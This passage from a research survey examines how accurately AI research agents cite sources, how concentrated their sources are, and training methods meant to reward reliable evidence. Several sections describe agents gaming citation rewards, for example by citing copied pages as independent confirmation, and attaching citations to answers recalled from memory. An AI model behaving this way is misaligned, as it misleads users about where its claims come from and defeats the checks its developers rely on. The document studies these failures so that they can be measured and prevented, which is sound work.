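The first results come from systems that Du and colleagues tested in April and May 2025. The last column is estimated from the other two.

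| System | Citation accuracy | Supported pairs per report | Unsupported pairs per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32 | about 2 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31 | about 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111 | about 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 41 | about 12 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 39.4% | 8 | about 13 |

Gemini's reports contained by far the most supported statements and also the most unsupported ones. Rewarding the number of supported statements would favour reports like these, while rewarding accuracy might produce an agent that makes only a few safe citations.

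Some of these scores may be too high. Rao and colleagues say the measure assumes that cited pages can be retrieved. If it leaves out dead links, and 18.5% of Gemini's links are dead, then only about 66% of Gemini's citations pass all four tests (0.814 × 0.815). This figure is rough because some pages may have gone offline after Du and colleagues tested them, and one address can support several statements.

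More recent scores on the same measure are lower. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports FACT scores, apparently for citation accuracy, of 0.468 for Open Deep Research running on GPT-5 and 0.414 for Step Deep Research running on Step-3.5-Flash. These are open frameworks, whereas the 2025 scores were for commercial products, so the lower scores don't show that citations have become worse.

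Yu and colleagues also had GPT-5 look for claims with no support in anything the agent had retrieved. It found them in 25 of 100 reports from Open Deep Research and 80 of 100 from Step Deep Research. GPT-5 may have been lenient towards the reports it had written. But if the difference is real, two agents with similar citation accuracy can differ greatly in how often they make unsupported claims.

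*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rated reports from nine systems, including the newest commercial ones, on 40 tasks. Its evidence scores cover both the quality of the sources and their support for the claims. They combine a judge's ratings and are not percentages of citations. ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86.1 out of 100, Claude Research with Opus 5 scored 69.6, and Qwen Deep Research came last with 39.6. These scores are less certain than the overall scores, because the judge and human reviewers agreed only 58.75% of the time when they compared pairs of reports on evidence, the lowest figure for any of the five qualities they compared. Several of the researchers helped to build LongCat-DeepResearch, which came second on evidence.

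### Working links without support

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether the links cited by 14 models opened, whether the pages were on topic, and whether they supported the claims. Each model ran in a research agent with web search and answered questions from a pool of 130, drawn from *DeepResearch Bench* and BrowseComp. A program extracted the citations, and LLM judges compared each sentence with the page it cited. The table shows the percentage of citations that passed each test for six of the models.

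| Model | Page opens | On the topic | Supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, measures support, because the judge compared each sentence only with the page it cited.

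For GPT-5.4, about half of cited pages don't support the claims they are cited for. A reader who clicks a few links might miss this, because the pages nearly always load and are about the right subject.

The way the program assigned citations probably lowered these scores. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no citation of its own, though the agent may have cited the page only for the last sentence. This may be one reason the scores are lower than those of the 2025 systems, along with the different models, questions and judges.

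### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. The table shows the percentage of citations that supported the sentences they were attached to.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

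Support from cited pages fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while more than 92% of the pages still opened and were on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that as the models collect more pages, they become overloaded with information and mix up facts from different pages.

Another possible explanation is that agents that search longer write longer passages, so the program applies each citation to more sentences. They may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support. Some samples also look small. Claude's percentages at ten calls, for example, are consistent with a sample of only 39 citations.

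The main test's results are hard to reconcile with a simple effect of search length. The leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls in that test, yet GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than it scored in the second experiment under any limit of ten calls or more. Still, the decline in both models is a good reason not to assume that longer searches produce better citations.

### What do these scores show about training?

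Rewarding agents for exact quotations as well as correct answers might not be enough to make them cite pages that support their answers. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) examined correct answers whose citations quoted the source word for word. The quoted text established the answer in 65% of cases for a Gemini model, 30% for Gemma 4, 27% for a Mistral model and 3% for a Llama model. One model quoted a sentence about last year's accounts as evidence that a company was not preparing a funding round. That answer would receive the full reward because it was correct and the quotation was exact.

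Models can also cite a page after answering from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested for this by changing a fact in every passage that contained it, so a model that still gave the original fact must have remembered it. Qwen2.5-7B did this for 35 of 425 claims and attached a citation to all 35, although no passage it could cite still contained the fact. It also cited sources for 96% of the claims it took from the passages, so readers could not tell from the presence of a citation whether a claim came from memory or from a passage. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined a model's internals and found that its decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

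Outcome training could strengthen this habit, because it rewards remembered answers too. Other parts of a research system can also leave claims poorly supported. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested one model that never opened a page, so it had only the search results as evidence. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) found errors at the searching, note-taking and writing stages of three open systems. They told the main agent not to use uncited information and gave it original snippets instead of rewritten notes, which raised the share of supported claims by 5% without retraining any model.

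*Cited but Not Verified* tested 14 models in the same kind of agent, so its results partly separate the effect of the model from that of the system around it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower on support than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.2. So newer models don't always cite more accurately, which one might expect if their training rewarded things other than citation accuracy. But the models also differ in how much they search and how they write, and their developers may have changed much more than the reward.

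Developers seldom publish enough to show how training affects whether cited pages support an agent's claims. OpenAI, for example, has not disclosed how much its deep research rubrics rewarded supported citations. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes how Meituan, a Chinese technology company, built its training tasks, but acknowledges that the system's scores do not isolate the effect of any one training stage.

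*CompareDR* offers some indirect evidence about the incentive. Its judge could check important claims against the cited pages before choosing the better of two reports. The judge's overall choices matched those of human reviewers on 69 of 80 pairs, whether or not Wu and colleagues included the results of these checks in the scoring. With only 80 pairs, the comparison could have missed a small benefit. But if people's overall preferences depend so little on whether cited pages support a report's claims, a reward model trained on those preferences would give an agent little incentive to cite pages that do.

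## How varied and how reliable are the sources that agents cite?

A citation can fully support its sentence and still lead to a poor source. Researchers find out which sites deployed systems rely on by sending the same questions to several systems and counting the sites they cite. Working out why a system cites those sites is much harder.

### Measuring concentration and overlap

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of citations that goes to the most-cited sites. If an agent makes 100 citations to five sites, which get 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5, the top two get 80%. Researchers more often report the share of the top 20 sites.

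The Gini index takes every site into account:

G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2U²·x̄)

U is the number of sites, x_i is the number of citations to site i, and x̄ is the average per site. G is 0 if every site gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one of many sites gets nearly all of them. In the example, the differences between pairs of sites add up to 250, or 500 because the formula counts each pair twice, so G = 500 / (2 × 25 × 20) = 0.5.

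The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a second agent makes the same 100 citations and also cites 20 more sites once each. The top two sites' share of citations falls to 67%, but the Gini index rises to 0.72 because the added sites have far fewer citations than the most-cited ones. Most people would say the second agent's sources were more varied, so a higher Gini index doesn't always mean less variety.

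Researchers measure the overlap between two systems' sources with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sites that both cite by the number that at least one cites. If each cites ten sites and they share two, the overlap is 2/18, or 0.11. A difference in the length of the lists can also lower the index. If one system cites five sites and another cites those five and 15 more, the overlap is only 0.25.

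### Variety is not reliability

None of these measures depends on whether the cited pages are right. Ten content farms repeating the same false claim would count as varied. A single source may also be enough for some questions, such as a statistics office for a country's unemployment rate. Variety helps more when no single source is authoritative and the sources reached their conclusions independently.

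In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) had two agents each compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses 18 times. The agent built on an OpenAI model cited only 21 different sources across its reports, while the agent built on an Anthropic model cited 391. Nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings, received 94% of the OpenAI agent's citations. On average, two of the OpenAI agent's reports had 44% of their sources in common, compared with 5% for the Anthropic agent.

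The narrower list isn't necessarily worse. A company's filings are an excellent source for last year's revenue but a poor one for weaknesses its managers would rather not discuss. Sharma and Suchdev did not check whether the financial claims were correct, so their figures don't show which agent's sources were more reliable.

### How concentrated are the citations?

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 120 questions to ten Chinese and American systems in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations. The top 20 sites received 70.8% of the citations from Wenxin, the assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu, but only 20.5% of those from DeepSeek. The publishing platform Baijiahao alone received 20.0% of Wenxin's citations, the most of any site.

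Three of the Chinese systems often cited sites owned by or closely tied to their parent companies. The last column compares the share of their citations that went to these sites with the share from the other systems.

| System | Parent company | Citations to the parent's sites | Ratio to other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | Baidu | 24.4% | 13.7 |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 25.9% | 13.5 |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 14.2% | 6.3 |

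The companies may favour their own sites, or competitors' search engines may have poor access to those sites. Only Wenxin cited Baijiahao, which fits either explanation.

Frequent citation is also weak evidence that editors control what a site publishes. On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of a system's ten most-cited sites. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 such platforms, and found low or moderate barriers to both on 15.

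*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) covers only news. Its data came from Search Arena, the public voting site described earlier, and included about 33,000 citations of news outlets.

| Provider | Top-20 share | Gini index | High-quality outlets | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 0.83 | 96.2% | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Google | 31.9% | 0.69 | 92.2% | 26.3% | 0.8% |
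| Perplexity | 28.5% | 0.77 | 89.7% | 23.6% | 1.2% |

Perplexity had a smaller top-20 share than Google but a higher Gini index, as in the invented example. It cited 1,430 different outlets, many of them only once or twice, while Google cited 881.

OpenAI's models had the most concentrated citations and also the largest share from high-quality outlets, defined as those scoring above 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines several published ratings. About a fifth of the news citations went to unrated outlets.

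Yang describes the political pattern as a pronounced liberal bias, although most citations went to outlets in the centre. The scores are based on what registered Democrats and Republicans shared on Twitter, so they describe an outlet's audience, not its accuracy. The tilt is consistent with the controlled tests by Khan and colleagues. But Yang's data don't show which outlets the search engines offered, so the tilt may have come from the search results.

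In 1,534 comparisons, users' votes were not significantly associated with either the quality or the political leaning of the outlets. A reward model trained on those votes would therefore give an agent little extra reward for citing better outlets.

### How many of the cited pages did AI write?

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, sent 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four systems. They then ran the text of the pages the systems cited through Pangram, which detects AI-written text. Of the 19,154 pages they could read, Pangram classified about 16% as AI-written.

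| System | Average citations per answer | Gini index | AI-written pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 0.65 | 7.3% |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 0.56 | 9.4% |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 0.60 | 14.7% |
| Copilot | 8.4 | 0.49 | 27.8% |

Copilot spread its citations most evenly and cited the largest share of AI-written pages. Across the four systems, the 25 most-cited sites received 24% of all citations but supplied only 3% of the AI-written pages. Rewarding an agent for citing many different sites could therefore lead it to cite more AI-written pages. The reported share of AI-written pages for each system may be too low, because the totals seem to include pages that the researchers could not read.

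Detectors make mistakes in both directions. In one test, Pangram correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts. That test can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but such a rate would explain only a small part of the 16%. Allaham and Diakopoulos also tested Pangram and a rival detector, GPTZero, on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. Assuming AI wrote all the articles, Pangram missed 31% of them and GPTZero missed 30%. The two detectors classified 19 of the articles differently.

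A third detector labeled a much larger share of ChatGPT's cited pages as AI-written. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues, 2026) collected 615 citations from ChatGPT's answers to 100 health questions. The detector could classify only about half of the cited pages, and it labeled 22.6% of those as AI-written. In the other audit, Pangram flagged 6.4% of the pages that ChatGPT cited on health. The two audits used different questions and dates, so the detectors may not account for the whole gap, but these percentages are clearly rough.

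AI-written pages can also be accurate. Some of the pages Pangram flagged were on government sites, and a human author may have used a model only to tidy the wording. Neither audit checked the pages' claims, so neither measured reliability.

### Reputable publishers and credible domains

Jacques and colleagues found that 75.7% of ChatGPT's health citations led to established institutions, a category in which they included Wikipedia and news outlets. Ten organisations received 52.8% of the citations, led by Wikipedia, the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic.

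The pages often gave little sign of how anyone had checked them. About 61% listed no references, and 70% had no statement of medical review. Such statements appeared on 71% of pages from commercial health sites but only 13% of those from government sources. A training reward for review statements might therefore favour a commercial site over a health ministry. Many of ChatGPT's sources are probably reliable, but this audit measured only their authority, which was high.

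*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compared the sources cited in Google's AI-written summaries with the ordinary results on the same page, using a credibility rating that scores whole domains from 0 to 1. The summaries' sources averaged 0.73 and the ordinary results 0.61. But the first ordinary result scored slightly higher on average than the summaries' sources, at 0.78 against 0.74.

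The result also depends on whose ratings are used. The summaries scored higher than the full page of results on two other sets of ratings, while a third showed no significant difference. All of these ratings apply to publishers rather than individual pages, and many cited domains have no rating. Xu and colleagues also found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the summaries' claims, and that whether a claim was supported had little to do with the quality of the sources.

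### Do different systems cite the same pages?

In *Scoring With the Engine*, Tannenbaum (2026) compared ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity on the same prompts on one day in June 2026. The average Jaccard overlap between two systems' cited pages was 0.0079, and in 84.9% of comparisons the two systems cited no page in common. Counting sites instead of pages raised the overlap to only 0.027.

These figures come from 15 prompts, all about software for making companies more visible in AI search, which Tannenbaum's company sells. The prompts also called for recommendations, which many pages could support equally well, so agreement would probably be higher on a question about a census figure.

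Larger audits also found low overlap. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared Google Search, its AI Overviews (the summaries that Xu and colleagues studied) and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model on thousands of queries. The average overlap in pages between any two of them was 0.11 to 0.18. Some of this disagreement is chance, because when the researchers ran the same query twice, the overlap between the two runs was 0.78 for Google Search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini.

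Two systems can share many of their most-cited sites and still cite different pages for a particular question. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, Google's AI search and Grok had eight of their ten most-cited sites in common, an overlap of 0.67 (8 of 12 distinct sites). Reddit topped both lists, but a reader who asks both systems about the same product may get different links.

If 50 good pages answer a question, two careful agents may pick different ones, so low overlap doesn't show that one of them has chosen badly. Two agents that agree may have found the same popular error.

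### Why reinforcement learning may not be the cause

The audits don't show whether outcome rewards cause these patterns, including the heavy use of a few sites. None of them compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, and several other things affect which sources a product cites.

One factor is the search index, because products that use different indexes could cite very different pages even if they ran the same model. Grossman and colleagues compared ordinary Google and Bing results for 100 queries, using a measure of overlap that gives more weight to the top of each list. The overlap between the two was 0.14, lower than the overlap between Google Search and Google's own AI products, which was 0.23 for AI Overviews and 0.21 for Gemini.

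Which sources a model cites also depends on which publishers give it access. Gemini never cited the BBC, Reuters, the *New York Times* or 18 other popular publishers that appeared regularly in Google Search and AI Overviews. All of them block the crawler setting that lets Gemini use their pages. An auditor who saw only Gemini's citations might mistake this lack of access for a judgment that Reuters is unreliable. Licensing deals can instead give a model more access. OpenAI has content deals with several large publishers, and its models gave 22.8% of their news citations to Reuters, 12.2% to the Associated Press and 7.0% to the *Financial Times*. It isn't possible to tell from Yang's data whether such deals affected the citations.

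Products also differ in how many sources they show, from an average of 6.5 citations per question for Qwen to 52.2 for Grok in the audit by Liu and colleagues. A system that makes only 40 citations in total must give at least half of them to its top 20 sites, even if it never cites the same site twice. The top-20 share also varies with the type of question, and in that audit it was typically 31% for news questions and 47% for product recommendations.

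Tannenbaum summarises the difficulty in a formula:

P(cited) = P(exposed) × P(cited | exposed)

A page is "exposed" if it reaches the point where the system could cite it. Suppose one system finds a county's birth register for 80% of relevant questions and cites it in a quarter of those cases, while another finds it for only 20% but always cites it. Both cite the register for 20% of the questions, so a count of citations can't distinguish them, although the second makes far better use of the register. Exposure depends on the model as well as the search engine, because the model writes the queries.

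An agent may prefer popular sites but get fewer of them from its search than an ordinary Google search returns. This would reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* reports that the sites agents cite are, on average, more popular than those in their search results. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini took 28% of its sources from the 1,000 most popular sites, compared with 38% for Google Search.

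### Separating the search engine from the agent

Some audits cover more of the search process. Sharma and Suchdev recorded the queries, the sources returned and the sources cited. When they asked for special attention to growth or resilience, the Anthropic agent's queries changed detectably, but there was no detectable change in the sources returned or cited. They don't attribute the differences between the Anthropic and OpenAI agents to the models, because the tools and settings also differed. The OpenAI agent opened documents and searched within them, while the Anthropic agent wrote its reports from search results alone.

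Such records may be incomplete. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) compared the pages that systems visited, according to their logs, with the pages they cited. Perplexity's Sonar models left many relevant pages uncited, and Gemini gave no citations in 92% of its answers. GPT-4o's logs matched its citations almost perfectly, possibly because OpenAI disclosed only some of the pages visited.

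*User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit in which AI Overviews cited AI-written documents more often than human-written ones, even after adjustment for each page's position in the search results. This suggests that ranking alone doesn't explain the preference, but the AI-written pages may simply have answered the questions more directly.

In a controlled experiment, researchers would train several copies of one model with an outcome reward. They would also assemble a fixed collection of pages from many publishers and check the accuracy of the sources. The original model and the trained copies would then answer the same new questions, using this collection, the same search engine, and the same limit on citations. Any consistent change in the sources cited would come from the training.

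The researchers could test how the training had its effect by swapping search results between the trained model and the original. Each model would then choose from the pages that the other's queries had found. The numbers below are invented and show the share of citations that go to reliable sources.

| Who chooses the sources | Pages found by the original model | Pages found by the trained model |
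|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 58% |
| Trained model | 53% | 61% |

Here training raises the share from 50% to 61%. Better queries account for eight of those points, and better choices among the results account for the other three. The researchers could test whether those three points come from the publishers' names or from the pages' contents by swapping the names and keeping the text the same, as Song and colleagues did with shops and hotels.

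Repeating the experiment with a second search engine would show how much the index matters. Outsiders can't do any of this with ChatGPT or Gemini, because they have no access to the models from before search training, but they could do it with open models, which they can train themselves.

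## Can training be changed so that agents prefer reliable sources?

Developers who want an agent to choose better sources can change the documents it trains on, the score it receives or the way it searches. Each approach has improved some part of agents' behaviour, but none tested so far rewards an agent for choosing sources with a good record. They reward something easier to measure, such as whether a cited page supports a claim, and an agent can learn to exploit that measure too.

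### Copies of a false claim

*EchoSpec* studies false claims that appear on many pages. It used 1,114 questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article and left those articles in the collection. It then added one, three or eight short pages that stated the same wrong answer in different words, without evidence. Each search returned three passages, and agents could search up to four times.

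One question asks when the person for whom William Flannery worked as an architect entered publishing. Flannery's article says he worked for William Randolph Hearst, and Hearst's article says he entered publishing in 1887. When eight added pages gave the year as 1890 instead, Search-R1 searched once, retrieved three of those pages and answered "1890".

Eight copies overturned 58–73% of the answers that had been right with the original collection, across five models without search training and seven published search agents. These percentages are based on fairly few questions. Search-R1, for example, had answered only about a quarter correctly.

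The copies misled agents mainly by keeping them from finding the original article. They filled the top results, and agents tended to stop searching once a passage contained an answer. In the closest analysis, three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model found the original in 53–72% of runs with one copy and 20–31% with eight. With eight copies, they adopted the false answer 25–34% of the time if they had found the original and 70–85% if they hadn't. Some of this gap may exist because the original was easier to find for easier questions.

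Ordinary outcome training had two opposite effects. With eight copies, a model trained on exact match found the original in 31% of runs, up from 20% before training. But when the trained model missed the original, it gave the false answer 82% of the time, up from 70%, probably in part because it had stopped declining to answer. Two other models fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-3B often abstained before training, and afterwards it gave the false answer more often with eight copies (71.5%, up from 62.5%). Llama-3.1-8B had rarely abstained, and its rate of false answers fell slightly, from 70.0% to 66.7%. Each comparison rests on one training run.

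### Training on altered collections

*EchoSpec* trains agents on altered versions of the same collection, each with a known right response.

| Change to the collection | Response that earns the full reward |
|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the original passage | The original answer |
| Add pages that state a false answer | The original answer |
| Add pages that state the true answer | The original answer |
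| Edit the original passage so that it states a false answer | The new, false answer |
| Hide the original passage and others that give the answer | Abstaining |

The added true and false pages have the same wording apart from the answer, so neither their style nor their number should reveal which are false. But in the test sets, a simple text classifier could still tell them apart somewhat better than chance.

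Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a habit that the agent never shows, and untrained models rarely search past the copies. Training therefore begins with demonstrations, which the experimenters call a verification warm-start. A 32-billion-parameter model receives a hint naming the articles that lead to the answer, and searches for them. The experimenters keep a run only if the model finds the original passage and answers correctly, or searches at least three times before correctly abstaining. They also discard runs in which the model mentions the hint or uses an article's title before it has appeared in the question or the results. They then remove the hint and train the smaller model to imitate the remaining 3,582 runs.

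### What should a wrong guess cost?

After the demonstrations, the agent learns by reinforcement learning with a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −c and abstaining 0. If the agent's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p·1 + (1 − p)·(−c) = p(1 + c) − c

This is better than abstaining only if

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the agent should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. With c = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with c = 0, as under exact match, the agent should answer if it has any chance of being right. *EchoSpec* uses c = 0.1, which gives a threshold of only 9%. It also reduces the reward for a right answer to 0.25 if the agent never retrieved the original passage. This raises the threshold to 0.1 / (0.25 + 0.1), or about 29%, which gives the agent a reason to keep searching.

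These thresholds assume that the collection contains an answer to the question. When the experimenters have hidden the evidence, abstaining earns +1, so an agent that suspects this should be more cautious about answering. The thresholds also apply to the agent's confidence that its answer matches the answer key, and the key may be wrong.

GRPO's usual calculation can cancel the penalty. Suppose that two of eight rollouts abstain and six answer wrongly. With c = 0.1, the rewards are two zeros and six scores of −0.1. The mean is −0.075 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. With c = 3, the mean and the standard deviation are both 30 times as large, and the advantages are exactly the same. In general, if k of G rollouts abstain and the rest are wrong, the advantages are

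abstaining: +√((G − k)/k)    wrong: −√(k/(G − k))

and c has disappeared. These are also the advantages from the first example of GRPO, in which two rollouts were right and six were wrong. When no rollout finds the answer, the algorithm reinforces abstaining as strongly as it would reinforce a right answer. With c = 0.1, GRPO in this form drove abstention on answerable questions to 61–79% within 50 steps.

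Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation fixes this. Each abstention in the example then gets only +0.075. If the two rollouts had been right instead, each would have gotten +0.825, eleven times as much. In shorter experiments with this kind of reward, raising c from 0 to 0.2 increased abstention on questions with hidden evidence from 31% to 45%, but lowered accuracy in the unaltered collection from 24.7% to 20.9%.

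### How much did the altered collections help?

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns of figures come from tests with eight false copies, and the first shows the share of previously right answers that switched to the false answer. The last column covers questions with hidden evidence.

| Training | Gave way | Found the original | Right answer | Abstained, evidence hidden |
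|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Exact match | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with the penalty, no demonstrations | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 32.5% |
| Demonstrations only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% | 33.1% |
| Both stages, no penalty | 29.3% | 28.7% | 19.5% | 20.6% |
| Both stages, with the penalty | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |

The full method more than halved the rate at which the agent gave way, compared with exact-match training. Removing the penalty made almost no difference to how well the agent resisted the copies. The demonstrations and the practice with altered collections seem to have taught the agent to keep searching, while the penalty made it more likely to abstain. Simply making an agent search more helps much less. Search-R1 still gave way in 55.5% of cases when the experimenters forced it to search at least three times.

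But the fully trained agent still found the original passage only about a quarter of the time, and often avoided the false answer without finding the true one. It also wasn't very good at detecting missing evidence. It abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was hidden and on 27.8% when it was available. It accepted the false answer in 19.0% of cases when the model that wrote the false pages had also written those used in training, and in 38.8% when a different model had written them for other questions.

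The agent also became less likely to accept true claims that were repeated. With eight copies of the true answer, it answered 44% and 43% of questions correctly on the two test sets, compared with 63% and 51% for Search-R1.

The method rewards tracing a claim back to the page that supports it, which is one useful part of judging sources. It doesn't reward reliability, and when the experimenters edit a false answer into the original article, the agent earns the full reward for repeating it. The search results contain no information about publishers, so the agent can't learn which publishers to trust. An agent could also do well by treating the Wikipedia article at the end of the chain as the truth, a habit that would mislead it when Wikipedia is wrong.

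### Planted misinformation

*MetaResearcher* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) proposes a training environment that comes closer to testing reliability. The environment would start with LiteResearcher's virtual copy of the web and add false articles in the style of prestigious journals, along with otherwise accurate articles with some false paragraphs. Some documents would change over time, so an agent might find a paper, a later retraction and then a study that partly confirms the original result. Because the false pages would look respectable, an agent that relied on appearances would lose reward.

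Yu and colleagues describe planned experiments and report no results, so their 20% gain in robustness is a hypothesis and their training curves are projections. The experiment by Yang and colleagues described earlier gives some reason for doubt, because it also planted false answers during training and hardly changed how often models repeated them. However, *MetaResearcher* specifies that careful analysis should be able to expose the planted errors, which wasn't always possible in that experiment.

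The proposed reward also includes two terms for visiting many different domains. An agent that opened one page on each of five content farms would get the full score for domain variety, while one that opened five pages on a national statistics office's website would get a fifth of that. Another term rewards the agent for writing that an earlier line of search was unproductive, and the agent could learn to write this whether or not it was true.

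### Extra reward for a supported chain of evidence

Other methods change the score instead of the documents. Proof-of-Use, VERITAS and Huang and colleagues' SOAR reward an agent for using its evidence or correctly stating where its answer came from. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rewards the agent for supporting every step that leads to the answer.

Before training, a language model splits each question into single-step statements with blanks for the things the agent has to find. The perfume question would become "[X] is the singer behind the perfume Curious" and "[X] was born in [Y]". A judge counts a statement as met if it passes three tests:

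- The agent's final response names whatever belongs in the blanks.
- The cited pages support the completed statement.
- The statement connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported statements.

The reward is

R = (1 − α)·R_answer + α·R_answer·(s / s_max)

where R_answer is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, s is the share of statements met, s_max is the highest share in the group, and α is 0.3. Suppose two rollouts both answer "McComb, Mississippi", but one supports both statements and the other only the second. They get 1 and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A rollout that answers "Houston" gets 0 however well it cites its sources. The agent can therefore learn from a group in which every answer is right, which is impossible with an ordinary outcome reward.

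Zhang and colleagues trained models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on the same 2,234 questions, with and without the extra reward. The reward raised average accuracy across four tests by 5.1 points for the smaller model and 2.6 for the larger. The gains grew to 8.0 and 6.0 points when the agents could work with twice as much text as in training. They also compared versions of the larger model on BrowseComp questions that every version could complete. Of about ten statements per question, the model met an average of 4.5 before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after ordinary outcome training and 5.2 after training with the extra reward. Ordinary training therefore seems to have made the agent slightly less thorough.

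Their experiments also show how an agent can exploit a looser version of this reward. Without the requirement that statements connect to the answer, the smaller agent learned to find things that fitted individual statements but had nothing to do with the answer, and its BrowseComp accuracy fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. Giving the extra reward to wrong answers as well lowered accuracy to 13.3%. Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 cited addresses, because an agent could otherwise cite a huge number of pages on the chance that some supported its statements.

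The remaining reward is for whether a source supports the agent's claim, so the agent gets as much credit for citing a fan site that names the right town as for citing the birth register. The method doesn't check intermediate facts against known answers, so the agent can also get credit for a wrong step supported by a false page, as long as the final answer is right.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STAMP*, use supported citations to decide which steps of a rollout deserve credit. They found that 83.5% of the steps in successful rollouts produced none of the evidence needed, while 7.0% of those in failed rollouts did produce some. Their method traces each supporting page back to the search that first found it and adjusts that step's advantage:

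A′ = A·(1 + sign(A)·k)

where k is the step's credit, always less than 1. If k is 0.3, a useful search in a successful rollout gets 1.73 × 1.3 = 2.25 instead of 1.73, and one in a failed rollout gets −0.58 × 0.7 = −0.41 instead of −0.58. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised accuracy by 2.0, 5.5 and 3.0 points on three tests. A wasted visit to a fan forum in a successful rollout still gets +1.73, though, and the extra credit again depends on whether a page supports a fact, regardless of the page's general reliability.

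### Do the citations come from independent sources?

Several pages that support an answer may all repeat one original source. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao assistant that had passed a correctness check. In 33.2% of them, several cited URLs led back to the same source.

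They trained a reward model to read the question, the retrieved pages and the answer, and to apply up to six checks in order. It gives a label from 1 to 7 based on which check fails first. The first three checks are whether the main claim has a relevant citation, whether at least two cited sources support it, and whether those sources are independent. Later checks concern disagreements between sources, including whether the answer gives proper weight to authority and recency. The reward is (label − 1) / 6.

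Zhao and colleagues used this score alone to train a model that wrote answers from pages already retrieved. On 512 questions, the average label from a separate judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19. The training did not reward correctness, and the model could not search for better pages, so the experiment shows only that the model got better at handling the sources it was given.

This is the most direct attempt to stop an agent from treating copies as confirmation. But the order of the checks means an agent can earn more by citing a copy. An answer that cites only the birth register fails the second check and earns 0.17. If it also cites a page copied from the register, it reaches the third check, fails there and earns 0.33, even though the copy adds no evidence. An answer could also earn the full reward by citing two independent pages that are both wrong. Zhao and colleagues recognised that an agent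 might learn to present copies as independent sources, and designed a check that flags labels higher than the available pages can justify.

### Criteria that change during training

DR Tulu's training addresses exploitation by revising the rubric as the agent learns. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and writes criteria from what it finds. During training, the model reads the agent's latest group of rollouts and adds new criteria. Some reward useful information found in one of the rollouts. Others penalise behaviour such as copying retrieved text word for word to score well on citations. The software keeps the new criteria whose scores differ most between rollouts and drops any on which all the rollouts score the same.

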